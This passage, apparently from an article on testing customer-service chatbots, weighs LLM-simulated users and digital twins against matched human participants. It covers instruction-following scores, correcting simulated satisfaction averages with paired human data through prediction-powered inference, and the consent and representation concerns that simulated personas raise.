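The score is strict because one broken instruction fails the session. Tasks average 5.7 criteria, so a simulated customer that meets each criterion 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 84% of sessions (0.97^5.7).

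How well a model follows instructions also affects the number of turns, the measure on which simulated users often look most like people. Across the seven models, the agent's average number of turns correlated at 0.955 with the instruction score, and the choice of model changed that average by 26%. A close match with people on turns may therefore depend on which model the team chose.

Claude wrote the criteria and graded the sessions, and one of the researchers checked only a small sample of its work. In 54 phone-support sessions, the simulated customer skipped an action it should have performed, but Claude still passed 23 of those sessions on every criterion. Where the railway team has a log, it should check what the passengers say they did against the log.

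Discarding every session in which the simulated user breaks an instruction could bias the results, because some tasks probably cause more of these failures than others. It is safer to correct the prompt, rerun all the tasks and report the share of sessions that still fail.

Jain and Sandhu stress that their score measures how well simulated users follow instructions, not how realistic they are. Real passengers sometimes open with their booking number too. The check shows whether the sessions tested what the team intended, but only a comparison with people can show whether real passengers behave that way.

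### Adding a matched group of people

The team now recruits 160 passengers, 80 for each version. Each passenger first fills in a background survey, and the team builds a digital twin from that survey alone, so that the persona contains nothing from the session. The passenger and the twin then get the same task and the same version. The sample should include enough people from the groups the company worries about, such as older passengers and people writing in a second language, to analyse each group separately.

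The results might look like this:

| | Twins, A | People, A | Twins, B | People, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: messages per session | 6.1 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Outcome: claims handled correctly | 76% | 61% | 89% | 80% |
| Rating: satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

The twins' message counts are within the one-message limit. Their success rate for version A is 15 points too high, so the team can't use it to predict people's success rate. Like people, the twins succeeded more often with version B, but their success rate rose by 13 points, compared with 19 for people.

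The twins rate B slightly higher than A for satisfaction, but people rate it 0.3 points lower. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.91, as in the Rufus study, the 95% interval for the drop runs from almost zero to about 0.6, so the team can't rule out a drop larger than its limit. The team should keep A for now and ask passengers what bothered them about B. Perhaps they didn't like that the assistant already had information on which train they had taken.

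Combining behaviour, outcomes and ratings into one score would probably have put B ahead and hidden the problem. Reporting the three separately also shows the team which simulated results it can reuse after the next change.

### Correcting simulated averages with human data

The paired sessions can also improve an estimate for the whole customer base. Hullman and colleagues describe two ways to validate simulations as evidence about behaviour. The first is to adjust prompts or training until simulated and human results look alike. This is useful for exploration but doesn't guarantee that the results will match in the next study. The second, statistical calibration, uses human data to correct the simulated estimate and is valid under stated assumptions.

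Prediction-powered inference is a calibration method that is easy to do by hand:

corrected average = average of all twins' ratings + average of (person's rating − twin's rating) over the pairs

Suppose the company has survey answers from 5,000 passengers and tests version B with a twin of each. The twins' average satisfaction is 4.25. In the 80 pairs, people averaged 3.6 and their twins 4.2, so the company subtracts the 0.6 difference from 4.25 and gets a corrected average of 3.65. This is slightly above the participants' 3.6 because their twins averaged 4.2, compared with 4.25 for all twins, which suggests that the 80 participants were harder to please than the average passenger.

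The correction removes the twins' bias. Whether it also makes the estimate more precise depends on how well the twins predict individual ratings. With *n* pairs and so many extra twins that their random error hardly matters:

variance with people alone = σ_P² / n

variance with the correction ≈ (σ_P² + σ_T² − 2ρσ_Pσ_T) / n

Here σ_P and σ_T are the standard deviations of people's and twins' ratings, and ρ is the correlation between a person's rating and their twin's. The Rufus study had standard deviations of 0.91 for people and 0.59 for twins. The correction reduces the variance only if

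ρ > σ_T / (2σ_P) = 0.59 / 1.82 ≈ 0.32

Below that, subtracting the twins' ratings adds more noise than it removes. At a correlation of 0.5:

0.91² + 0.59² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.91 × 0.59 ≈ 0.639, compared with 0.91² ≈ 0.828

That cuts the variance by about 23%, so 80 people give as precise an estimate as about 104 would without the twins.

The team can avoid the risk of extra noise by multiplying every twin's rating by ρσ_P/σ_T before applying the correction. If the twins' ratings are uncorrelated with the human ratings, the multiplier is 0 and the estimate is the human average.

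| Correlation between person and twin | Change in variance, plain correction | Change in variance, with the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +42% | 0% |
| 0.2 | +16% | −4% |
| 0.32 | about 0% | −10% |
| 0.5 | −23% | −25% |
| 0.8 | −62% | −64% |

In practice the team has to estimate the multiplier from the same pairs, which costs a little precision when there are few of them.

The gain from current simulated users would probably be small. The Rufus study doesn't report the correlation between people's ratings and their twins', but the best correlation that SimulatorArena found for single conversations was 0.36. As a rough guide, that correlation would cut the variance by 13% with the multiplier, about as much as adding 12 people to a group of 80. Recruiting 12 more passengers is simpler if they are easy to find.

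The method also requires the participants to be a random sample of the passengers the estimate is about, or the correction will fit the wrong population. All the twins must come from the same model and the same kind of data. Running the original 80 twins again adds nothing, because their average appears in both parts of the formula and cancels out.

Each version also needs its own correction. People rated A 0.2 points lower than their twins did. Applying that difference to B would give 4.25 − 0.2 = 4.05, well above the 3.65 estimated from B's own pairs. A team that changes the product without repeating the human test makes this mistake.

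### The case for wider use

Recruiting participants is sometimes so hard that a team's only realistic choice is between simulated users and no test at all. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve studies for industry partners that used only simulated respondents. One study used 900 patient personas across nine combinations of region and age in India to look for barriers to health care. In another, 200 personas in each of four specialist roles, including oncology pharmacist, reviewed the same patient record.

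Simulated users also allow comparisons that developers can't make with recruited participants. To test a car assistant, Zhu and colleagues made 50 pairs of personas that were identical except that one volunteered its travel preferences and the other gave them only when asked. When the task was to cancel a stop, the assistant satisfied the preferences of the personas that volunteered them 18 to 44 percentage points more often, and this held for all three models used to simulate the user. The finding is believable because it depends little on human psychology. An assistant that doesn't ask about a preference will often miss it, and developers can fix this by making the assistant ask.

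The researchers built on the infrastructure of MatrAIx, where two of them work. MatrAIx's *Simulate Before Reality* advertises 8.3 billion personas with 1,290 attributes and offers chatbot tests covering "customer satisfaction" as well as task completion. Its front page includes no comparison with real users, which a large number of personas can't replace.

Zhu and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for human testing and warn that their error bars don't measure the difference between simulated and real users. Some results suggest useful questions. In a test of a professional network's website, about 98% of simulated visitors reached the sign-up page but only about 1% said they would register, mostly because of worries about identity checks and stored documents. A team could ask ten prospective members whether they share those worries, but the 1% figure is useless as a forecast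 of adoption.

Other results depended heavily on the personas. In the patient-record study, Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.928 between simulated specialists' roles and their main priorities with persona descriptions and 0.063 without them. Real specialists in the same role presumably disagree more than the simulated ones did, and Chen and colleagues found that simulated survey respondents exaggerate differences between groups. In a test of two revisions to a client contract, one revision led by 17 points with personas and trailed by 15.5 points without them, though the prompts also differed in other ways.

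Several results went in the same direction for all three models, which makes one model's quirks a less likely explanation. But all three could misrepresent patients or pharmacists in the same way.

### Consent and representation

Replacing participants with simulated users raises ethical objections even if the simulations are accurate. A person in a usability test knows what it is about and can refuse a question or leave, but her digital twin will answer questions she would have refused, and can keep doing so for years after the only session she agreed to. A company that builds digital twins should ask for specific consent to this use, state which products it will test with them, and delete a person's twin if she withdraws.

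Personas without a real counterpart avoid that problem, but they leave out the people they are meant to represent. Some services turn a one-line description, such as a low-income immigrant parent who speaks no English, into an interview transcript and research notes. No such parent has taken part, been paid or had a chance to bring up something the company didn't think to ask. Jain and Sandhu warn that even a simulated user with a high instruction score may underrepresent dialects and accessibility needs. Teams are most tempted to simulate the groups that are hardest to recruit, but they also have the fewest human answers from those groups to check the simulation against.

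Simulated users also have an ethical argument in their favor. Testing an unfinished design on people can waste their time or harm them, and developers should catch a health chatbot's dangerous advice with simulated patients before a sick person sees it. This justifies running simulated sessions before a human study, not instead of one, because patients will use the finished product whether or not anyone consulted them.

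The wording of results can also mislead readers. Zhu and colleagues state that all their responses are synthetic, yet their summary of findings includes lines such as "Pharmacists prioritized medication compatibility". Someone who sees that line in a slide deck will assume that real pharmacists were asked. Writing "simulated pharmacists" every time would prevent the mistake.
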